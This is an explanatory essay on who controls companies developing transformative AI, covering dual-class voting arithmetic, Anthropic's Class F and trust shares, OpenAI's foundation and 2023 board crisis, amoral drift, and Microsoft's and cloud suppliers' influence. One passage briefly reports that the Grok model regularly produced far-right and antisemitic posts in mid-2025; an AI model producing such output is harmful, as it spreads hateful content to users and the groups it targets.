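# Who Controls Transformative AI: How Ownership of Firms and Patents Could Shape Its Development

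## What it means to own and control advanced AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop the systems that might bring about this change, and the people who control those companies decide what to build and whom to sell it to. Economists have begun to study that power as a subject of its own. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists decision-making power among nine "Grand Challenges", alongside growth, income distribution and safety. A narrower question within that challenge is whether the technology's later development depends on who holds the power.

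### Transformative AI and general-purpose technology

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), a post for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added three more concrete descriptions and counted AI that meets any one of them as transformative. AI systems might be able to do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives the transition. They might do, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might be the main driver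 of the transition.

All three concern effects on the world, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. That makes the term broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and broader than superintelligence, an intellect far beyond people in almost every domain.

The meaning of "transformative AI" has never been settled. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most newcomers misunderstood the definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that people were calling AI transformative for its effects on business, which fell far short of Karnofsky's standard. Some economists have since used stricter definitions. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reserves the term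 for AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reserve it for AI that can do all human cognitive work. The choice of definition matters for arguments about control because a company with an extremely good AI for weapons research and nothing else might already own a transformative technology under Karnofsky's definition, but not under the stricter ones.

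The economy of 2026 does not yet meet any of these definitions. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* says AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow applications such as coding. Evidence about who will steer transformative AI therefore has to come from today's AI companies and older technologies, and some of that evidence may not apply.

General-purpose technology is an older and looser idea from economics. It means a single recognisable technology that starts with much room for improvement, spreads through the economy, comes to have many different uses and changes other industries. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer, and AI now appears beside them. So does lean production, the Japanese method of manufacturing with little waste. Few people would compare lean production to the industrial revolution, so a technology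 can be general-purpose without being transformative. The variety of uses matters for control because the owner decides which uses to work on first, in addition to how much to make and at what price, as the owner of a single-use technology does.

### Four things that "owning AI" can mean

Someone who "owns an AI" may have shares or votes in a firm, hold rights over a technology, or operate the computers that run the AI. These roles are often split among different people.

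A share gives its holder a claim on a firm's profits and value, but does not by itself let the holder direct the firm's work. Bostrom (2025) observes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that anyone with a brokerage account can buy stock in Meta or in Alphabet, Google's parent company, but a few holders keep the controlling stakes in both.

The people who hold a firm's votes direct it by electing the directors, who appoint the executives. The executives choose which products to develop, whom to sell them to, at what price and with what limits on their use. This list comes from Bostrom, and it fairly describes what control over an AI company consists of in practice. Control also matters because no contract can cover every event, so somebody must decide the cases that contracts leave open. In the theory that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use, the owner of an asset has this leftover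 authority over it, called "residual rights of control". Such cases are common in AI because new models can do things that nobody foresaw when they signed the contracts.

Someone with no stake in a firm can own rights over the technology it uses. For example, a university might hold a patent and license it to a company, with conditions attached. A patent usually lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling a published invention for 20 years from filing. Other know-how is protected only as a trade secret, for as long as its owner keeps it secret. In AI, the most valuable secret is often the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that training produces. If a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it, and the developer keeps only whatever power the licence terms give it.

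Running AI models also takes machines, and a company that provides this service can evidently have a large part in the use of AI without having developed the models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day by August 2026. It puts this at twice the volume that OpenAI's interface for software developers had handled at the end of March.

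Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, goes further and argues that whoever controls the inputs, namely data, computing power, expertise and energy, controls AI. Part of the argument is about cost. In a formula that Kasy takes from researchers at DeepMind, a language model's prediction error is

L = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28 + L₀

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, A and B are constants, and L₀ is a floor that no amount of scale can get below. The small exponents make progress expensive. Halving the part of the error that depends on model size takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the part that depends on data takes about twelve times as much text. OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by July 2025, much of it for computing power, and Kasy thinks spending on this scale has shut non-commercial developers out of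 the race. That explains well why there are so few competitors. It is less convincing as an account of who decides: a company that rents out data centres can turn a customer away, but it does not ordinarily choose what the customer trains.

### When votes and money come apart

Control rights are the power to decide what a firm does, for instance by electing its directors. Cash-flow rights are rights to a share of its profits and value. If every share carries one vote, shareholders hold the two in equal proportion. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) gives the example of Electrolux, the Swedish appliance maker, where they were split. Investor, the Wallenberg family's holding company, had about 95 per cent of the votes in Electrolux but less than 7 per cent of the equity. It could decide almost any question there alone, while other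 shareholders took more than 93 per cent of the resulting gain or loss.

A gap like this can change what a firm works on. Suppose a controller must choose between project X, worth 100 in total, and project Y, worth 120. X also brings the controller private benefits, which the other shareholders do not share, and these are larger by 3 than the private benefits from Y. (The totals of 100 and 120 include them.) The controller keeps all of the private benefits but only a fraction α of everything else, α being the controller's share of the equity. In the model of Bebchuk and colleagues, the controller picks the worse project, X, whenever

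V(Y) − V(X) < ((1 − α)/α) × ΔB

where V is a project's total value and ΔB is the difference in private benefits. With half the equity, the right-hand side is 3. Y is better by 20, so the controller picks Y. With a tenth of the equity, the right-hand side is 27, and the controller picks X. At Investor's 7 per cent it would be about 40.

Bebchuk and colleagues were concerned with self-dealing, but their algebra applies to any private benefit, including fame, a political cause or the satisfaction of curing a disease. Someone with full control but a small stake has more room to sacrifice other people's profits, for good purposes or bad. How far controllers do this is an empirical question, since law and concern for reputation can restrain them even where their own stake does not.

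### From control to later technology

The argument that ownership shapes AI's development has three steps. First, someone holds the power to decide. Second, whoever holds that power chooses the first uses, meaning the applications that receive money, computing power and staff earliest. Third, those uses leave behind money, skills, equipment and rules that make some later work cheaper or more likely than other work, which economists call path dependence.

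An imaginary AI company whose controllers put hospitals first would hire people who understand clinical records, sign agreements for medical data, and learn how to get a diagnostic tool approved by a regulator. Its next medical product would then cost less than its first product for an army. If the controllers had started with the army, the company would instead have security clearances and secure data centres, and its next military product would cost less than its first medical one.

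At every link, the test is whether a different controller would have chosen differently. If any plausible controller would have done the same, control doesn't explain the outcome, however complete it looks on paper. For example, a founder who approves a coding assistant when demand is strong and every rival already sells one has exercised power but hasn't changed the direction of AI development.

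It can be unclear who holds the power. The host government can block a company's product or stop the development of a model, whoever the company's shareholders are. Competition can also limit owners' influence over which uses come first. Bostrom notes that if one company passes up a profitable product because it thinks the product is harmful, another may sell it instead. The refusal then changes who earns the money and perhaps when the product arrives. Much of what the first uses leave behind may be the same whichever use came first, since a data centre built on hospital fees can also run military software.

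Nobody can rerun history with a different owner, so testing an owner's influence requires comparisons. Researchers can compare a firm's plans before and after control changes hands, or compare the choices of two firms that have the same potential buyers but different controllers. Refusals that cost a controller money are especially informative, provided that rivals did not immediately do what the controller had refused to do.

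### The leading developers in late 2026

How soon a rival can step in depends on how close the rivals are in capability. In early December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable models of their time): Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and Amazon also build large models in the United States. China's leading developers include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Moonshot's model scored 55 in October on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google had 53. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models take to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December,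 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model.

If a lag of about three months holds, and if scores on a general index reflect performance in the use in question, then a use that every American lab refused to serve would still become possible for others about three months later. They would need powerful hardware, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

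### Why the question is sharper for AI

Whoever decides on the customers and terms of use for a general AI model has more influence over its uses than they would with most products, whose design settles much of what buyers can do. A manufacturer of dialysis machines cannot turn them into weapons by a vote of its board, but with new instructions and perhaps some further training, one language model can summarise patient records for a hospital, write copy for an advertiser and plan supply routes for an army. Bostrom expects highly capable general AI to help with military planning, drones, weapons research and cyber operations even if nobody designed it for those uses.

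The owner also has a say in how the model behaves for all of those customers. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on human ratings of its answers, and Kasy argues that the owner's values enter most explicitly at this stage. The example is Grok, the model Elon Musk controls, which was regularly producing far-right and antisemitic posts in mid-2025, whether or not anyone wanted that result. Kasy also argues more broadly that the most bitter disputes over AI, such as those about screening job applicants for likely union members or selecting bombing targets in Gaza, arise because people object to the system's goal, and seldom because the system failed to achieve it. Those were separate systems, each with its own purpose, whereas the owner of a general model controls many such choices of purpose.

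AI may also enlarge what an owner can control. Firms have traditionally left many decisions to local managers because those managers knew things headquarters did not, such as what a café's neighbourhood liked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI turns such knowledge into data that headquarters can own. In their model, once AI has done this, central ownership is certain to produce more if λ > 1 + 3a, where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and a is the share of that value, before the multiplication, that the manager could get without headquarters. If a manager could get a fifth of it, joint direction would have to raise the value by more than 60 per cent to meet this condition. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek conclude in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that if AI makes central planning efficient, who controls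 AI becomes the central question in political economy.

In the same volume, Chatterji, Rock and Talamás make the opposite prediction. They expect large companies to lose some of their advantages once any start-up can use expert-level AI. Both predictions could be true if thousands of small firms rented AI from a handful of suppliers, which would still set the terms. The suppliers would have less power if customers could easily switch. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that cheap open models will turn AI models into a commodity, in which case owning a frontier lab would give much less power over what AI is used for.

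## How a few people can outvote the owners of an AI firm

Most investors in a frontier lab have almost no say in running it. The founders of Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic hold a majority of the votes at their companies, although other people own most of the shares. Founders usually get this control through dual-class stock, in which some shares carry more votes than others. At OpenAI, a charitable foundation appoints the directors.

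### The arithmetic of unequal votes

Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of a company's shares, each with k votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder's share of the votes is

ks / (ks + 1 − s)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder who owns 10 per cent of the company has 52.6 per cent of the votes, because 10 × 0.1 = 1 is more than the other shareholders' 0.9. A founder who owns a fraction s of the company, with k votes a share, has a majority whenever s is greater than 1/(k + 1). That threshold is about 9.1 per cent at ten votes a share and 4.8 per cent at twenty. Below it, the founder's share of the votes falls quickly, to only 34.5 per cent for a founder with 5 per cent of the company and ten votes a share.

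A founder moves closer to losing voting control by selling or giving away shares, or when the company issues new stock to other people. AI companies issue a great deal of stock to pay for computing power. A company can protect its founders' control by selling the public shares with no votes, as Alphabet does with its Class C stock, or by fixing the founders' percentage of the votes in its charter, however many shares they own.

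Such arrangements used to be unusual. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did.

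Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, all have shares with extra votes. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15 per cent of Meta's shares but has more than half of its votes.

| Company | Who can outvote the rest | Share of votes | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
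| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | just over 50% (early 2025) | about 12% (early 2025) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | over 50% | under 15% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | about 79% (before its 2026 listing) | about 42% (before its 2026 listing) |

Shareholders elect the directors at all three companies, so these four men can choose every board member, although Page and Brin must agree with each other. Musk differs from the other three because he bears a large part of any loss himself.

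Meta's recent history shows how much control such votes give. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged Zuckerberg to cut staff and limit spending on virtual reality, which was costing Meta more than $10 billion a year. Altimeter had no way to force him, but Meta's share price had collapsed, and within weeks he announced 11,000 redundancies. He carried on with virtual reality, and the division responsible has now lost more than $60 billion. Shareholders seem to have influenced how many people Meta employed but had much less effect on what those people built, which is what matters for the direction of a technology.

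### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a more elaborate share structure. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for investors, describes five classes of common stock.

The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each and a claim on profits. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on 20 November, after investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Class N shares have the same claim on profits but no votes, except where the law requires them. They belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, and generally turn into Class A shares if an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

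The other three classes carry no claim on profits and exist only to distribute power. The single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and it belongs to the Founder LLC, a company that the co-founders own. All the Class A shares together carry the remaining 49.9 per cent, however many Anthropic issues. The founders also own Class A shares, so their total vote is somewhat higher than 50.1 per cent.

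The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, also holds a single Class T share, which it uses to elect a majority of the board. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which let them vote on a few specified matters.

#### How the founders vote

The Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic has called him a co-founder, as Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

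A majority of the members, which is four people, decides how to cast the Class F votes. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A resolution that Class A holders support by 60 to 40 would then pass by 60 to 40 overall. Public shareholders therefore have real power over general resolutions only when the founders are deadlocked.

The share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. If only three were left, two of them could direct 50.1 per cent of the vote. Dina adds that the founders can name successors in confidential, ranked lists, so investors cannot know in advance who might inherit a founder's say.

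#### Why they can give their shares away

Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity. With ordinary dual-class stock that would end their control. Lichtenberg reports that each of them owned about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares came to about 5 per cent of the company. On those figures each founder had about 1.4 per cent and the seven together about 10 per cent. (The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* had earlier put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 per cent, one of the smallest for any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades.)

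If everyone else's shares had one vote each, ten-vote shares would have given the seven founders about 52 per cent of the votes before their gifts of stock. After the gifts, they would own about 2 per cent of the company and have 17 per cent of the votes, and would need about fifty votes a share to keep their majority. The Class F share avoids this problem because it carries 50.1 per cent of the votes however much stock the founders own. Lichtenberg notes that a co-founder could give away 98 per cent of their stock and still have a say in the controlling vote.

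#### What the trust can do

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the general vote, which the founders dominate, fills the other three. Just before the offering, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), holders of ordinary stock chose two directors, the Amodeis, and investors with voting preferred shares chose one. With the offering, outside investors thus lost the one seat they had controlled.

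Sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, and trustees serve one-year terms that the trust can renew without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trust has room for five trustees and had four in autumn 2026: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If they disliked a contract or a product, they would have to appoint directors who would overrule or replace the executives.

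On paper this makes the trust the stronger body, since a board majority can dismiss a chief executive and the Class F share doesn't carry that power. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the founders will largely run the company for as long as they hold the Class F share, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Earlier in October, loops had found no way in the company's charter for other shareholders to override the trust without its consent, and guessed that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. No known dispute between the trustees and the founders has shown which side would prevail.

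The design also provides for the founders' departure. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups, each elected in a different year for a three-year term. A hostile buyer of Class A stock could then replace only some of the elected directors at each annual meeting, and the trust would still appoint a majority of the board.

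### OpenAI's foundation and the crisis of 2023

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it created a subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money and pay them a return up to a fixed limit. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with no limit on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the equity. Microsoft, which also has a licence to OpenAI's technology, received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors got the rest.

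The foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can remove them. That right is separate from its 26 per cent stake, which later share sales may have reduced. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Listing its shares could change the percentages again.

The foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust because it picks the whole board, but it is less independent of the company. When the new structure began, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the Group, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, had obtained some safeguards during the negotiations, including the power of a foundation safety committee to stop the release of a model.

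Formal and actual control have already clashed once at OpenAI. In November 2023 the non-profit's board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Investors in the subsidiary could not vote for board members. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day.

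The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but its decision lasted only five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. By the following Wednesday, OpenAI had announced that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

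The board controlled the company's name, contracts and model weights, but it couldn't make anyone work there. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, which already had OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, the directors would have controlled very little. Control rights over an AI lab are worth much less if its researchers can leave together for somewhere with equivalent computers.

The directors were partly responsible for their own weakness. They gave employees and investors hardly any explanation, had no permanent successor ready and went through two interim chief executives in three days. If they had published their evidence on the first day, they might have kept more of the staff on their side. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors later testified about Altman misleading them when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial, and that Musk lost the case in May 2026. Altman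 also had to make concessions, returning without a board seat and accepting an outside investigation, which cleared the way for him to rejoin the board in March 2024.

The episode is strong evidence about what happens when a board removes a popular chief executive against the wishes of staff whose wealth depends on the company. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could refuse a particular customer or delay one product, since few employees would resign over that. Anthropic's trustees would probably find it even harder to replace Dario Amodei, because his co-founders lead much of the work and hold the Class F vote.

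### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained how a takeover can lead a company to do harm that most of its shareholders would rather avoid. They called this "amoral drift".

A hypothetical firm is worth $100 million if it operates cleanly and $110 million if it pollutes, but polluting does $50 million of damage to other people. The firm has many small shareholders, who each care a little about the damage. If they vote on whether to pollute, each knows that their vote matters only if it decides the outcome. A deciding vote to pollute would earn that shareholder a tiny share of the extra $10 million but cause all of the damage, so even mildly public-spirited shareholders vote for the clean plan.

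Then a bidder who intends to pollute offers $105 million for the firm. Each shareholder who sells gets part of the $5 million premium whatever the others do, and any one sale is very unlikely to decide the outcome. Because each person can take the gain without feeling responsible for the harm, nearly everyone sells and the firm pollutes.

While Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares exist, their fixed block of votes prevents anyone from taking over the company by making an attractive offer for its Class A shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* article, argues that the pursuit of profit can still weaken the unusual structures of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic through people they can't do without, such as large investors and star employees. The behavior of OpenAI's staff and its largest investor in 2023 largely fit this argument.

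Computing bills also give the founders a reason to satisfy customers and investors. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale of stock, so it can pay that year's bills without more money from either group. The rest has to come from customers or new investors. The founders can sell new stock indefinitely without losing a vote, but they don't control its price.

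OpenAI's history is the best evidence that AI firms drift from their missions, and that public officials can stop that drift. OpenAI has removed the limit on investors' returns. In December 2024 it also proposed ending the non-profit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan the following May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to block the restructuring. The charter alone probably couldn't have kept the non-profit in control.

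An older case is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The two sides later fought over the brand's political statements, and Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive, David Stever, for supporting them. In an article about a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, Fortune counted only three companies that had ever given guardians of a company's mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. It judged that the arrangement had failed spectacularly at Ben & Jerry's and had already broken down once at OpenAI. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Ben & Jerry's guardians, unlike Anthropic's, had a parent company above them.

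### The case for founder control

Founders who can't lose a vote can refuse profitable work or spend years on something that investors dislike. In a letter accompanying the prospectus, Anthropic's founders promised to keep advertising out of Claude, the company's AI model, because revenue targets would create pressure to hold users' attention. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) recounts that they also reserved the right to develop AI more slowly for safety, even if this put the company at a competitive disadvantage. If ordinary shareholders held most of the votes, they could vote out a board that kept such promises after the promises became expensive.

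It is unclear whether the founders will keep them. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that the company does not intend to slow the most advanced development on its own. Anthropic's example of restraint in the letter is better evidence, since the company did hold one model back from wide release because of its ability to carry out cyber attacks.

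Financial returns offer limited support for founder control. In Ritter's figures, which go back to 1980, technology companies with dual-class stock did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks in the three years after listing, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. But the founders who can insist on extra votes are those with unusually promising companies, so that promise may explain both the votes and the returns. A high share price also does not show that the people in control chose good uses for the technology.

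Giving equity away makes the founders even freer. If the seven founders act together, the formula of Bebchuk and colleagues implies that they would accept a loss in Anthropic's total value of up to 9 times their extra private benefit when they own 10 per cent of the company, and up to 49 times when they own 2 per cent. The formula leaves out that founders who care how much the receiving charities can spend still have a reason to protect the share price. Even so, the pledge reduces the founders' financial stake in the results of their decisions. This is an advantage to someone who trusts the founders but the main objection for anyone else, because shareholders cannot replace them.

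### Bostrom's proposal for open global investment

Under Bostrom's proposal, called open global investment, existing private firms would develop AGI and sell shares to anyone in the world, including foreign citizens, pension funds and governments. The host country would regulate and tax the firms. Bostrom compares this with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and with an international laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva.

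His case is partly that company law, stock exchanges and property rights already work, while a new international body would take years to negotiate. He also argues that foreign ownership would reduce conflict. If Indian savers and Norwegian pensioners own part of an American lab, its success makes them richer, and their governments have less reason to fear or sabotage it. A national programme would offer them no comparable benefit.

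Bostrom's model does not require one vote per share, so the Anthropic offering is a fair test of what foreign shareholders would get. Anthropic set aside up to 80.1 million shares for retail investors in nine European countries. Vonk reports that European and Swiss retail investors received 9.65 million shares, worth about $800 million at the offer price. That was roughly 1 per cent of the main offering and about 0.05 per cent of the company. Anthropic warned Class A holders in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

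Such shares do spread the financial gains, at least to people who have savings to invest. Anthropic expects to pay no dividends in the foreseeable future, so for now shareholders can gain only by selling at a higher price. Foreign shareholders also give a host government some reason to hesitate before seizing a company, though no one knows how much they would deter it in an emergency. A listed company also has to publish its accounts and a list of its risks, which anyone can read.

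Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can also sue directors for failing to balance profit against the stated public purpose. In a listed company, they need 2 per cent of the stock or $2 million worth of it, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 Anthropic shares, a stake within reach of a charity or a small fund. The people the purpose is meant to benefit can't sue unless they own stock. Judges also give directors wide latitude if their decision was informed and free of conflicts of interest, so a suit is more likely to draw attention to a decision than to reverse it.

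None of this lets the public choose what AI is used for. Equal votes might not either, because the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine tenths of the stock that households hold, and large fund managers cast many of the votes on behalf of their clients. Distributing votes more equally would still make controllers easier to remove, which open investment on Anthropic's terms does not do. Class A shareholders will gain some of that power if the founders' share lapses, but even then they will elect only the directors whom the trust does not appoint.

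## How suppliers, licensees and rival firms gain influence without votes

Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 per cent, according to Zinner, and neither can vote its shares on general matters. But both companies rent Anthropic the computers that run Claude, sell Claude to their own cloud customers and develop models that compete with it. Microsoft appoints no directors at OpenAI, but for years it had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. If companies like these can change what a lab builds or whom it serves, the people who control the votes have less power than they appear to have under the voting rules.

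### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. The partnership gave Microsoft rights only to technology OpenAI made before it reached AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no rights to models made after that.

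This clause let the non-profit's directors keep the most powerful systems from a commercial partner. It also gave the two companies a reason to disagree, since OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by disputing the declaration, and the definition of AGI is vague enough to support either side.

Microsoft's rights to anything short of AGI were very broad. During the crisis of November 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". The remark appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law.

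The terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 made a declaration of AGI much less important. An independent panel of experts would have to verify it, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided, "with appropriate safety guardrails" for models made after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. (The access to research would end in 2030 in any case.)

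In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, though OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Fortune reported that the deal also lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from 2019, so Microsoft had been limiting how OpenAI could finance itself without having a vote. Until AGI was reached, OpenAI still had to use Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to sell access to its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. The exception was American national security customers, whom OpenAI could now serve on any cloud.

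Six months later the two companies dropped the AGI clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud triggered the change, because Microsoft thought the plan might break the contract. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) published in April, Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, although they normally appear on Azure first. It will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, however far the technology advances.

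The table shows who could have used OpenAI's most advanced models under each set of terms, leaving aside ordinary customers.

| Terms | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI, and anyone it chose to license |
| October 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft through 2032, and anyone else OpenAI chose |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, Microsoft through 2032, and anyone else OpenAI chooses | The same |

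Microsoft has gained access to the models that matter most for transformative AI, but it can no longer keep other companies from getting them. If OpenAI's foundation decided that some use of an advanced model was wrong, Microsoft would have to comply only as far as the licence's guardrails require, and the companies have not published those guardrails. OpenAI might limit Microsoft's use more effectively by keeping a model internal, because the October terms classed models meant only for internal use as research, and Microsoft's rights to research end sooner.

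It is harder to establish whether Microsoft has ever changed what OpenAI built. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), a report by the British think tank Common Wealth, says Microsoft pushed OpenAI to stop work on more advanced models and build an application of an existing one, which became ChatGPT. If that is right, a partner without votes helped choose the most influential early use of language models. But OpenAI released the more advanced GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, so any pause in that work was short.

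### Anthropic's landlords and lenders

Anthropic owns few of the machines it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, including at least $276.2 billion with three cloud companies that also compete with it. The minimums are $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, though *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that it pays only as the suppliers deliver.

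Bills of this kind can make it expensive for Anthropic to refuse a customer, even though they don't determine which customers it serves. A lab that has already paid for an idle computer saves almost nothing by turning work away, and loses the whole fee. If its computers are full, a refusal costs much less, because another customer can take the space. Anthropic's computers seem to have been full in 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure took 55 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of the year, compared with about 200 per cent a year earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. A company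 with spare machines would hardly have bought that capacity. The pressure to accept any paying customer would grow if demand fell short of the capacity that Anthropic has ordered for later years.

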